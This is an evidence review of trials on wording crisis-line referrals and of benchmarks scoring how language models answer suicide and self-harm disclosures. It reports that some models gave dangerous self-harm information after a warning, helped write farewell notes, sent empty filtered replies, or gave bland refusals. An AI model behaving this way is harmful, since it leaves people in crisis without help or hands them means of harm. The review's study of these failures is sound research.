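On the Koko app, anonymous users posted about stressful situations, and other users suggested more hopeful ways of seeing them. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019), software randomly assigned 39,450 people who signed up in August and September 2017 to one of two versions of the app. Classifiers then searched their posts for signs of serious, imminent physical harm, and human moderators reviewed the uncertain cases. The 1,580 users flagged this way became the trial's participants. They were probably young, since the average age in a separate survey of Koko users was 18.

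A bot messaged each flagged user immediately, asked what was troubling them, and showed crisis services suited to their country and problem. The 805 people in the control group then returned to the app. The bot asked the other 775, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Those who didn't answer "very likely" saw a menu of five reasons for avoiding crisis services. Tapping a reason opened a barrier reduction message of two or three sentences, which acknowledged the concern before correcting it. For example, people who feared a visit from the police read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

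The most common reasons were "I just want to chat" (53.1%) and not wanting the police called (42.5%). Other reasons were feeling their thoughts were too intense (30.7%), not trusting professionals (19.7%), and having no phone (13.7%).

Five hours later, the bot asked users whether they had tried any of the resources, and 652 people (41.3%) answered. Of those who answered, 48.9% in the group with the extra question and messages said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group (relative risk 1.23, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.46).

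With so many answers missing, the intention-to-treat figures are a safer guide. They include all 1,580 people and count a missing answer as a no:

- With the question and messages, 20.51% reported using a service.
- With the list of services alone, 16.14% did.
- The risk difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.0437 is about 23. So 23 people would need the extra question and messages for one more of them to report using a service.

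The paper reports a relative risk of 1.20 for this comparison, but 20.51 ÷ 16.14 is 1.27. This error doesn't affect the number needed to treat. A confidence interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the same counts, runs from 0.6 to 8.2 percentage points, so the true number needed to treat could be anywhere from 12 to about 180. A little of the gain also comes from the message group's higher survey response rate, which was 41.9% compared with 40.6% in the control group.

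The outcome is also a weaker measure than "used a crisis line" suggests. Someone who called and gave up during the recorded menu could truthfully say they had tried. For about four in ten of those who said yes, the researchers don't know which service it was. Of the users who had told the bot they weren't in crisis, 40.7% of those who answered still said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some of them had denied a real crisis, but people may also have answered imprecisely. The message group had just discussed the resources with the bot, which may have made them more willing to say they had tried those resources.

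I still think the result deserves weight, because the researchers tested a few sentences of automated text on people in distress and found a plausible, modest effect. But Morris co-founded Koko, so independent replication matters more than usual.

### The Dutch trial

The Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people complete it each month and 70% of them score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tried to raise that share with messages inspired by Koko's.

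The trial randomized 1,222 people aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not already likely to contact the helpline. Everyone first chose a reason they might not want to talk to a counselor. The control group of 612 then read the site's usual general advice. The other 610 read a text written for the reason they had chosen, with quotes from counselors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone could click either "exit" or "helpline."

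Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who got the tailored text clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got general advice. The odds ratio was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). As a relative risk, the interval is about 0.76 to 1.13, so an increase as large as the 23% among Koko's survey respondents is unlikely here.

The tailored text shows no benefit even after accounting for dropout. In that group 39.5% quit before the end, compared with 34.2% of the control group, perhaps because they had more to read. If everyone who quit counts as not clicking, 20.0% of the tailored group clicked, compared with 23.5% of the control group. Van der Burgt and colleagues also estimated the missing answers statistically and again found no benefit.

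The tailored text increased how likely people said they were to contact the helpline. Both groups began at about 2.4 on a five-point scale. The tailored group ended at 2.78 and the control group at 2.55. Because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether anyone contacted it later.

A shift of about a fifth of a point in stated intentions, measured straight after people read an encouraging text, is weak evidence of later contact. In the Koko trial, 31% of people who had called themselves "very likely" to use a service didn't report using one, while 43.3% of the reluctant ones did. Stated intentions carry some information, but a shift this small may not lead to many calls.

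### Whether the question did the work

The Koko trial found a difference between its groups and the Dutch trial didn't, which their designs might explain. On Koko, only the treatment group had to think about whether it would use a crisis service, while on the Dutch site both groups had to think about what was stopping them. These are the results we would expect if being asked is what leads people to use a crisis service.

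The Koko figures are compatible with either explanation. In the treatment group, 69.0% of the "very likely" people and 43.3% of the reluctant people reported using a service. If the question itself had no effect, the control group would have the same share of "very likely" people (21.8%), and 69.0% of them would also have used a service. About 32% of the control group's reluctant members must then have used one to produce its overall rate of 39.8%. On that assumption, the messages raised use among reluctant people from 32% to 43%.

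But the question itself could have made people consider the list of services more seriously, producing the same totals without any help from the messages. Nobody asked the control group this question, so its reluctant members can't be identified for a fair comparison. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking both groups in future trials. They also found that neither the type nor the number of barriers a person explored predicted whether they used a service. This is slight evidence against the messages having helped, but the groups were too small to settle it.

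On the Dutch site, about a third of participants in both groups clicked through to the helpline, while fewer than 10% of ordinary self-test users go to the contact page. Choosing a reason may have helped, but these participants had volunteered for a study, and their final screen had only two buttons, one of which was for the helpline. Showing an obvious button at the right moment could account for much of the difference.

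Asking what might stop a person from using a crisis service isn't always enough to get them to contact one. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, followed 74 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks, surveying them six times a day by phone. Whenever someone reported more than minimal intent to act, an automated tool offered crisis services, asked about barriers to using them and responded to the answer. It ran 221 times for 36 people, who responded 87% of the time. In 165 follow-up surveys, sent an hour later, nobody reported contacting a crisis service.

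The study had no control group, and an hour is a short time. The participants were also paid survey takers, many of whom had tried crisis lines before and disliked them. But the study shows that people can read a barrier message, tap through it and still not call.

A trial with three groups would separate the explanations. One group would see the crisis line number, another the number and the question, and the third the number, the question and an answer to the person's concern. Nobody seems to have run such a trial. According to a registry entry on Syfrah, a trial of barrier messages on RallyPoint, a social network for US service members and veterans, ended in March 2025 with only 29 participants. Even with more participants, it would not have separated the explanations, because only the treatment group got the question.

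There is little other evidence on online outreach. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) found only three studies of outreach messages to adults, of which only the Dutch trial was randomized. In an Israeli study it describes, volunteers replied to suicidal posts on a public question-and-answer site. Of 116 responses from the people they wrote to, about 70% were positive and 10% negative, though these figures exclude people who did not respond.

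The difference between the two explanations matters for a single-turn reply, which can guess at a barrier and answer it but can't wait for the person to choose one. If most of the benefit on Koko came from asking the question, an AI reply that only adds reassurance after the phone number would leave out the more useful part.

### A one-minute response instead of a number

*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a later Koko trial with users whom social media platforms had sent to Koko because they might be in crisis. The trial randomly assigned them to get either the 988 hotline or a one-minute "enhanced" response. Afterwards, 78.02% of the enhanced group said they had used the resources provided, compared with 38.64% of the hotline group. Ten minutes later, hopelessness had also fallen by 0.35 of a standard deviation more in the enhanced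 group than in the hotline group (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.67).

The sample was small. The hopelessness result covers 155 people, and the figures for resource use match 71 of 91 people in one group and 34 of 88 in the other. But the effect size reported for resource use is consistent with a sample of about 345. If that many people were randomized, roughly half did not answer about resource use, and those who found the response useful may have been more willing to answer.

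A yes may also have meant different things in the two groups. For people who got only the hotline, using the resource meant contacting a crisis line. Koko also has self-help courses that take five to eight minutes, and Dobias, one of Cohen's co-authors, evaluated three of them on Tumblr. If the enhanced response led people to something like these courses, many could have said yes without speaking to anyone. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the enhanced response increased access to "mental health resources," which is a broader category than crisis lines.

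The trial supports offering more than a phone number, but it doesn't prove that a better-worded referral doubles calls to 988. The fall in hopelessness may be more relevant to an AI reply. It was modest and short-term, but it didn't depend on what people counted as a resource, and the intervention took one minute, about as long as someone might spend reading a chatbot's answer.

### Why people don't contact crisis lines

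A single reply has room to address perhaps one fear, so it matters which fears are common. Three of these studies measured this, but each gave participants a different list of reasons. A dash in the table means that the reason wasn't on that study's list.

| Reason | Koko users who weren't "very likely" to use a service | Dutch self-test users | Coppersmith and colleagues' participants, at the start |
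|---|---|---|---|
| Just want to chat | 53.1% | – | – |
| Don't want police involved | 42.5% | – | 23% |
| Thoughts too intense | 30.7% | – | – |
| Don't trust or want professionals | 19.7% | – | 16% |
| Don't have a phone | 13.7% | – | – |
| It won't help | – | 21% | 66% |
| Problems aren't serious enough | – | 27% | – |
| Scared to talk about feelings | – | 19% | – |
| Would rather handle it alone | – | 12% | 35% |
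| Scared that people will find out | – | 11% | – |
| Too much time or effort | – | – | 16% |

The Dutch participants could choose only one reason, which lowers all of their percentages. Even so, the table shows how much the leading barrier depends on which reasons researchers list. Koko's developers knew that many users believed they weren't in danger and could manage alone. They left that reason out because a bot couldn't determine whether the belief was mistaken, and contradicting it might feel dismissive. If Koko's users had been able to choose it, the police might look less like the main barrier. When ResourceBot asked people who had just reported suicidal intent, only 5 of 82 responses were about the police, while 37 were "it won't help."

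"My problems aren't serious enough" misunderstands whom the lines are for, and one sentence can correct it. "It won't help" is harder to answer because it may come from experience. The 25 people in Coppersmith and colleagues' study who had called a crisis line rated its helpfulness at 1.12 out of 5 on average, far below what Gould's interviewees said. Both samples are skewed, since Gould interviewed callers who had agreed to talk about their call and Coppersmith recruited people who were still having suicidal thoughts. But a chatbot that tells someone the call will help may be contradicting the person's experience of an earlier call. The lines themselves can address part of this problem. An MDedge report on a 2026 survey of young adults with suicidal thoughts mentions calls for training counselors to respond more personally to texters.

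Replies need the most careful wording when they address the fear of police. A chatbot shouldn't copy Koko's figure of fewer than 1% for 988, because the published figure is fewer than 2% of calls. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) accuses the service of violating callers' consent and objects to its use of police, forced hospitalization and location tracking. It is a campaigning document from an organization that runs its own hotline, but it describes the outcome these users fear. If a reply promises that no police will come and they do, the person may not ask for help again.

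A chatbot that reassures everyone about police may also introduce the worry to people who didn't have it. On Koko, people read this reassurance only if they had tapped that reason.

### What search engine panels show

Search engines have been giving people a number and nothing else for much longer. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) studied suicide-related searches on Google and Bing by people in Hong Kong, Taiwan, the US and the UK. It concluded that helpline notices do no harm and that any benefit, measured by what people search for next, is small.

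That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. Google showed notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the US and UK. The main model of what people clicked on used Bing data, so the effect of a notice is almost impossible to separate from the effect of the country. The estimated effect of a notice was 9.3 with a standard error of 34, which is too imprecise to show whether notices changed what people clicked on.

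A more useful comparison is between Bing and Google users in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where only Google showed a notice. The two groups' later searches didn't differ significantly. In Hong Kong, 8.7% of Bing users and 3.6% of Google users went on to search for suicide prevention, a gap that chance could easily produce in a small sample.

The study also couldn't count phone calls, so someone who dialed the number would look the same in the search data as someone who ignored it. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) cites reports that these panels increased calls to the US hotline by 10% in some cases.

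Onie and colleagues counted calls from a hotline advertisement that they ran on US Google searches for 16 days in 2019. Google showed the advertisement 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls from the page it linked to, or about one call for every 163 showings. Many of those searches probably already had a hotline panel at the top, so some people seem to have skipped the panel and then clicked on an advertisement for the same service. The researchers suggest "banner blindness," the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a banner. Chatbot users could also ignore a boxed crisis notice that looks the same every time.

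Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of the 101 would have called anyway. A second campaign, in Australia, suggests that the people who most need the advertisement are less likely to click on it. People who searched for help clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts or intent.

The Australian study also randomly assigned people, after they clicked, to a general page or one tailored to their age group. About 25% of visitors to the general page took an action the researchers wanted, such as opening a list of services or staying for two minutes, compared with 21% on the tailored pages. The comparison may be unreliable, because an even split should not have sent roughly 2,800 people to one version and 3,400 to the other. But the result, like that of the Dutch trial, is no reason to assume that tailoring improves a referral.

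### What the referral should say

The table lists four things worth including in the reply, with invented wording for someone who doesn't want to burden their family. No trial has tested this wording.

| Part of the referral | Possible wording for someone in the US | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A working local number | "You can call 988." | Inferred. The trials gave everyone a route to help, so they can't show what the number adds. |
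| A way to type instead | "You can also text the same number." | Inferred from what people prefer and report using. |
| What will happen | "A counselor will ask if you're safe, and then listen." | Inferred. One trial included it in a much longer session. |
| An answer to one likely fear | "You don't have to tell your family first." | Tested on Koko and the Dutch site, where people had chosen the fear themselves. Results conflict. |

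The number has to work where the person is, and a chatbot may not know their location. Koko adjusted its list to the user's country. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (2026) lists location and language as one of seven areas to check. If the location is unknown, the reply can say which country its number serves and tell people elsewhere to contact their local emergency service if they might act soon.

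The case for offering text is fairly strong. ResourceBot users chose text 81 times and calls 19 times when asked which kind of service they wanted to see. Koko users who named a service had used Crisis Text Line more than three times as often as a suicide hotline. Texting also suits someone who "just wants to chat" or who can't talk without their family overhearing. But 988 has generally been slower to answer texts than calls, so the reply should encourage a person who may act within minutes to call.

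An AI reply can make calling a crisis line less of an unknown by describing what will happen. Ilgen, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Encouraging the use of the Veterans Crisis Line among high-risk Veterans*, tested a much more intensive version of this with 307 veterans who had recently been in the hospital for a suicidal crisis. In the treatment group, a therapist explained the crisis line, discussed how the veteran felt about contacting it, and then made a practice call with them. Over the next year, these veterans were less likely to report suicidal behavior than those who received enhanced usual care. A sentence in a chat can't replace that session, but it can accurately describe what to expect, including the survey that comes before a text conversation with 988.

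The chatbot has one advantage over Koko's menu in addressing the fear, because the person may already have revealed what is holding them back. In the example message, the person mentions the family, so the reply can address that concern without asking. It should not promise that the family will never find out, since a counselor who believes someone is about to die may send help to the house. If the message gives no clue, "You don't have to be in immediate danger to contact them" is a reasonable default. It addresses the most common Dutch barrier, is true of 988, and is unlikely to frighten anyone.

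If the person does mention the police, the reply should say that counselors can send emergency help but rarely do. Some people will decide against calling when they read that, so the reply should also offer a practical step other than the referral. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Leloup and colleagues, 2026) describes a French trial that will compare giving young people a list of resources with having a professional contact them on social media. The trial could show how many of the people who don't act on a list would respond if a professional wrote to them first.

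## What current models put in their replies

Current models usually recognize a crisis disclosure, respond kindly and suggest some kind of human help. They more often leave out a concrete step for the next few minutes or the right service for the person's situation. The most detailed evidence comes from *DistressBench*, which the AI company Scale AI released in October 2026. It tested 25 models from ten companies on all 718 of its simulated conversations, some single-turn and some longer. The models included versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3, and later versions may behave differently.

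### How DistressBench scores a reply

Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. Each conversation has a list of about ten rubric criteria, which are yes-or-no requirements such as giving the 988 number. An AI model drafted most of these lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. They weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation.

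An invented rubric for the person who doesn't want to burden their family shows how the scoring works. Suppose the reply names the suicidal thoughts, expresses sympathy, gives the 988 number and says nothing else.

| Criterion | Dimension | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that the person is thinking of suicide | Identification | 15 | Yes |
| Acknowledges the pain without agreeing that the person is a burden | Compassionate engagement | 12 | Yes |
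| Gives the 988 number | Actionable resources | 18 | Yes |
| Says to get emergency help if the person might act soon | Actionable resources | 15 | No |
| Suggests a step that could ease the distress now | De-escalation | 10 | No |
| Says that the AI is not a clinician | Disclaimers | 5 | No |

The reply earns 15 + 12 + 18 = 45 of the 75 points, or 60%. One sentence about emergency help would raise the score to 80%, and another inviting the person to try something that has helped before would raise it to 93%. A short reply can therefore score well. Replies also earn credit on two further dimensions, for avoiding harmful content and for not moralizing.

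Three AI models judge each reply, and the majority decides whether it meets a criterion. Their verdicts agreed with individual clinicians' verdicts slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.73 compared with 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). All three judges were also among the models tested, but the researchers found no sign that they favored models from their own companies.

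The researchers then rescored the replies with three different judges. The ranking barely changed, but the median model's score fell from 71.4% to 66.6%. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a given model is good enough.

### Single-turn scores and overall scores

Across all the models, single-turn replies earned on average 74.2% of the available points, compared with 68.5% for the last reply in a longer conversation. This comparison can't show whether models get worse as a conversation goes on, because the longer conversations describe different situations and their rubrics may demand more. The judges also scored only the last reply, so a model got no credit for giving a crisis line earlier if its last reply left it out. The researchers tried to measure decline directly by having clinicians rate every turn, but dropped the analysis because the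 clinicians' ratings hardly agreed.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest overall score, 88.4%, and Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, 41.2%. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 68.9%. Small differences mean little, because 13 of the 24 gaps between models ranked next to each other could easily be due to chance.

Few replies did everything the clinicians asked for. The median model met every criterion in 2.3% of conversations, and the best model did so in 40.4%. The clinicians' own example answers scored 98.7%, which shows that a reply can satisfy the rubrics. But an AI model drafted most of those answers and the clinicians revised them with the rubric in front of them, so the score isn't a fair measure of what a clinician would write unaided.

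### Which parts models leave out

The table shows the share of weighted criteria that models met in each dimension. These figures combine single-turn replies with the last replies of longer conversations, so they may be slightly lower than the figures for single-turn replies alone.

| Dimension | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Not moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
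| Compassionate engagement | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identification | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Actionable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best on rubric items about avoiding something and worst on items about offering something. The largest important omission is de-escalation, which covers practical steps to reduce distress. The best model reached 74.6%, so current technology can do much better than the median, though whether that would help anyone is untested.

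Average scores barely varied with urgency. They were 70.5% for people thinking about harming themselves, 70.0% for people planning it and 71.9% for people already acting. Scores for users under 18 were also nearly the same as for adults, but this is only weakly reassuring because the rubrics didn't require the different resources a minor might need. Among the 23 kinds of crisis, models scored lowest on self-harm without suicidal intent, at 62.8%.

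The 8.3% for disclaimers is the least informative figure in the table, though it looks alarming. (One sentence in the paper misprints the median as 83.3%.) The drafting model had to write a criterion for every dimension, so every draft included a disclaimer requirement, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one. The clinicians then cut the weight of disclaimers more than that of any other dimension, to about 5% of the total.

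Of the 25 models, 22 met between 5% and 11% of the disclaimer criteria. One met 84.6%, so models can include a disclaimer, but most companies' models usually don't. Removing these criteria raises a model's score by at most 3.9 points and leaves the ranking unchanged. In a short reply, a sentence about the AI's professional status takes space that could go to something the person could use that night.

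### What the missed resource steps were

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every identification criterion, it missed at least one resource criterion. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. A reply can miss a resource criterion and still give a referral. The invented reply above would count as a miss, even though it recognized the danger and gave 988, because it left out only the emergency instruction.

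To find out what the misses contained, the researchers examined 200 of these conversations at random:

- 94.5% offered a route to human help at some point, and 82.0% did so in the last reply.
- 58.5% encouraged the person to contact a crisis line or emergency service in the last reply.
- 8.0% offered no route that was adequate to the risk the person had expressed.
- 5.5% offered no route at all.

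The results for single-turn replies must be better than the 82.0% suggests. Only 11 of the 200 conversations offered no route to human help, so even if all 11 were among the 80 single-turn conversations, at least 69 of those 80 replies (86%) offered one.

If every reply that met all the resource criteria offered some human help, about 6% of all recognized crises (18.0% of 35.3%) would end with a reply that offers none. These figures are rough because an AI model did most of the coding, and a researcher independently checked only 20 of the 200 conversations.

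The problem was usually that replies made a general suggestion where the clinicians wanted a specific one. "Consider talking to a professional" suggests a way to get help, but it gives someone awake at 2 a.m. nothing to do until the morning.

The 35.3% also excludes about a third of the replies because they missed an identification criterion, though some of those may have been reasonable. Clinicians agreed less about identification than about any other dimension, apparently because the instructions were unclear about whether a reply had to name the danger or could show that it had recognized it by acting on it. A reply with "please call 988 now" but no mention of suicide could pass or fail.

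### Longer replies score higher

When models answered the same message, longer replies tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation was weaker (0.26) when the same model answered the same message several times, but it suggests the pattern isn't only due to better models writing more.

Muse Spark 1.2, which scored highest, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model and 111 for Llama 4 Maverick. At 240 words a minute, that takes about three minutes to read. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell to seventh and GPT-5.6 Terra came first. The adjustment probably goes too far, because including a crisis line or a coping step makes a reply longer, so adjusting for length removes some of the credit for including them.

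DistressBench has no general penalty for replies that are too long, so a developer who optimized for it could end up with replies that few people in distress finish. Dropout was higher with the tailored text on the Dutch self-test site, which gives some reason to worry about this.

Reply length was linked most strongly to compassionate engagement (0.40) and much less to actionable resources (0.19). The shortest quarter of replies missed a resource step in 36.5% of recognized crises, and the longest quarter missed one in 33.7%. Models could therefore fix most of these omissions without writing more, by replacing a sentence of sympathy with an instruction.

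### Whether the omissions were mistakes

A model might leave out a step because it can't recognize what is missing, or because its training has led it to favor a different kind of reply. DistressBench tested these explanations on 22 of the models. Each model was shown one of its own replies that had failed a criterion, beside a clinician's answer that met it, and was asked which was the better message to send. The replies were unlabeled, and the criterion was not shown. A second test showed the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it.

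For 85.0% of the points that models lost, the model hadn't chosen the reply that met the criterion as the better message, but picked it out when shown the criterion. Only 4.1% of the lost points were due to models being unable to tell the replies apart. The models' written explanations explicitly endorsed omitting resources in 39.4% of cases, de-escalation in 33.6%, and compassionate engagement in only 5.3%.

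Part of this preference probably concerns style. Models chose the alternative in 10.4% of cases when it came from a clinician and 34.0% when it came from another model. A model's later explanation also can't show what caused the original omission.

Some of the omissions may still be defensible. Someone with a passing wish not to wake up may find an instruction to call emergency services frightening or absurd, and in a continuing conversation the model could leave it out until there were signs of greater danger. That defense is much weaker for a single-turn reply, because the model has no later chance to add the instruction and can word it to apply only if the danger increases.

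### Replies that came back empty

Claude Fable 5 gave an empty last reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts (7.5%), and the newer Fable 5.1 did so in 1.7%. The empty replies came back quickly, carried a content-filter flag, and recurred for the same messages on every attempt, which suggests an automatic filter rather than a technical fault. The researchers used an intermediary service, so they couldn't tell whose filter it was, and people using Anthropic's own app may never encounter it.

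The filter rarely blocked direct statements about suicide. It blocked 1 of 120 replies about suicidal ideation and 1 of 120 about suicide planning, but 34.2% of replies in conversations about escalating agitation and 15.3% in those about uncontrolled anger. The researchers conclude that the filter responded to hostility more than to danger.

Their own figures complicate that conclusion. Each conversation also has a label for how far the person has gone towards acting. The filter blocked 17.8% of replies at the planning stage, compared with 2.4% at the ideation stage, and about two-thirds of all empty replies came at the planning stage. The filter may therefore have reacted to other kinds of plans, such as an angry person's plan to harm someone.

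For a single-turn reply, an empty answer is the worst failure short of a harmful one. Of the 176 runs of empty replies, 143 began with the model's first reply, so the problem isn't confined to long conversations. A benchmark that counts refusal as safe would have given all these empty replies the top score. The simplest remedy is for a product to show a fixed crisis message whenever a filter removes the model's text.

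### How often single replies are harmful

A separate study, *Between Help and Harm* by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, tested only single messages. It gave each of 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets to five models three times, with no instructions or earlier conversation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so they are no longer current. Another AI model rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

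Overall, between 0.26% and 2.79% of each model's replies were harmful. Those rates are misleadingly low because about 60% of the messages did not describe a crisis. The rates for messages about suicidal ideation and self-harm are higher:

| Model | Harmful replies to suicidal ideation | Harmful replies to self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 1.14% | 2.88% |
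| llama-4-scout | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| grok-4-fast | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The differences among the first three models are too small to rely on. The AI judge's ratings differed from a human expert's by more than one point about 16% of the time, compared with 5% between two experts, and each model answered only 139 different messages about self-harm. Judging errors are unlikely to explain grok-4-fast's high rates. All five models did worse on self-harm than on suicidal ideation, and DistressBench's newer models also scored lowest on self-harm.

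Harmful replies from grok-4-fast and llama-4-scout typically opened with a warning or a suggestion to get help, then gave the dangerous information anyway. A check that only looked for a crisis line could have passed some of them. These replies were more common when the message asked for information without saying why, which is also when there is the least reason to suspect a crisis.

Bland replies were more common than harmful ones. When people disclosed suicidal thoughts, 26.9% of gpt-4o-mini's replies scored in the middle of the scale, often because they apologized, declined to help and suggested a professional. The newer gpt-5-nano more often gave crisis resources and simple calming techniques, and its replies to suicidal ideation averaged 4.93 out of 5.

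That near-perfect average should not outweigh DistressBench's lower scores for newer models. Under the protocol in Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' preprint, a fully appropriate reply to suicidal ideation also asks whether the resources helped. A first reply can't sensibly ask that, so the AI judge must have applied the standard loosely.

Newer tests suggest that models encourage suicide outright much less often than before. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that models increasingly suggested support and supplied inappropriate help in the same reply. For example, a model might express concern but still help write a farewell note.

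These conversations had several turns, so the results don't give a rate for first replies. But the problem can arise in a single message, and adding a hotline doesn't fix it unless the reply also leaves out the harmful part.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models tested by the company Mpathic mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. A test that uses only explicit disclosures would therefore make models look safer than they are for someone who writes "I just want everything to stop."

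### Naming the risk and inviting the person to say more

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues directly measured how often replies from one open model, OLMo-2-32b, state the danger plainly. DistressBench's 82.5% for identification doesn't show this. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed a new risk factor in each message, then marked what each of the 829 replies contained.

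In its first reply, the model named the risk an estimated 85% of the time when the client mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but only 27% of the time (95% confidence interval 16% to 43%) when the client mentioned past suicidal thoughts. It almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. Across whole conversations, 41% of replies gave a specific resource and 14% invited the client to keep talking. The model was about a sixth as likely to make that invitation by the seventh message as in its first reply.

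The low figure for suicidal thoughts doesn't show that models ignore three-quarters of crisis disclosures, because past suicidal thoughts are different from current ones, and a reply might reasonably focus on how the person is now. OLMo-2-32b was also less capable than the leading models of 2025, and only one participant marked each reply. Still, the study shows that a model can sound warm and recommend help without mentioning the danger.

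Other models vary widely in whether they invite more conversation. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models and found that Claude and Grok 3 did so in 83% of replies, while the other four rarely or never did. Judd and colleagues consider the lack of an invitation a hazard, because a person who has just disclosed something painful may feel dismissed. Sentio is more neutral, because an AI that can't ensure someone's safety might do better to direct them firmly to a human.

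As with a closing question, an invitation makes sense only if the chat can continue, and it should come after the crisis line.

### Why some tests find that models guide people badly

Almost every first reply in Nepal and colleagues' test recommended outside help, but *DistressBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Bentley and colleagues, seems to contradict this. None of the ten general-purpose models they tested scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care, although the models did well at detecting risk.

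Much of the difference comes from what the tests count. Bentley and colleagues used VERA-MH, an evaluation developed at the mental health company Spring Health. One AI plays a user at risk of suicide and talks with the chatbot, and another judges the whole conversation. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 100 fictional users and conversations of up to 30 turns. The test rates chatbots on how well they detect risk, ask about it, guide the person to human care, offer support and respect the limits of AI.

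Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested an earlier version of the rubric with clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, and its standard for human care is demanding. A chatbot should give specific crisis resources, encourage both professional care and human connection, address reasons for not seeking help, and suggest evidence-based coping strategies. The most serious flaw sets the rating, so a chatbot that gives the right crisis number but responds poorly to a user's reluctance to seek help loses the top rating. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the models withheld a crisis line.

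The VERA-MH rubric also corrects a weakness in DistressBench by penalizing chatbots that present resources in an overwhelming way. Clinicians applied it fairly consistently (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the AI judge agreed with their consensus about as well (0.81). But its standards don't fully apply to a single reply. A chatbot with 20 turns can ask about danger, get the answer and then discuss a fear of calling. A single reply that tried to do all of this would be overwhelming, which the rubric penalizes.

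Specialized chatbots don't appear to have solved the problem either. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, fell short when users showed signs of suicidal behavior. Only five were general-purpose models, and those are now more than a year old, so the study provides little evidence of what ChatGPT or Claude writes today.

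### Whether the crisis line works where the person is

The main benchmarks would miss many wrong phone numbers. DistressBench is in English and assumes US crisis services, so a model that gives 988 to users in any country earns the points. Most of VERA-MH's fictional users also reflect life in the United States.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues reserve the top rating for replies with resources that suit the person's location, but they gave the models only the message, which often contains no clue about the country. In their study, gpt-5-nano often listed helplines by region. This is safer than guessing, but it makes the reply longer, and someone in crisis has to search the list for their own country.

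A better test would send the same disclosure from accounts in different countries and then check every phone number in the replies, including whether the line is open and accepts calls from that user. It would have to use the consumer apps, because an app may have access to a user's approximate location when the model alone doesn't.

### How often each part appears

The table groups these results by part of the reply. The DistressBench figures are the median model's share of weighted criteria, not a share of replies. The figures from Judd and colleagues cover one model across seven-message conversations, unless otherwise noted.

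| Part of the reply | How often models include it |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the crisis | 82.5% of criteria (*DistressBench*); the first reply named the risk 27% of the time after a mention of past suicidal thoughts (Judd and colleagues) |
| Empathy | 85.2% of criteria (*DistressBench*); nearly every reply (Judd and colleagues) |
| A question about safety | 72.6% of first replies (Nepal and colleagues) |
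| A step to reduce distress now | 46.0% of criteria (*DistressBench*) |
| Any suggestion to seek outside help | 99.7% of first replies (Nepal and colleagues) |
| A specific resource or safety instruction | 70.3% of criteria (*DistressBench*); 41% of replies gave a specific resource (Judd and colleagues) |
| An invitation to keep talking | 14% of replies (Judd and colleagues); 83% for two models and rarely or never for four others (Sentio) |
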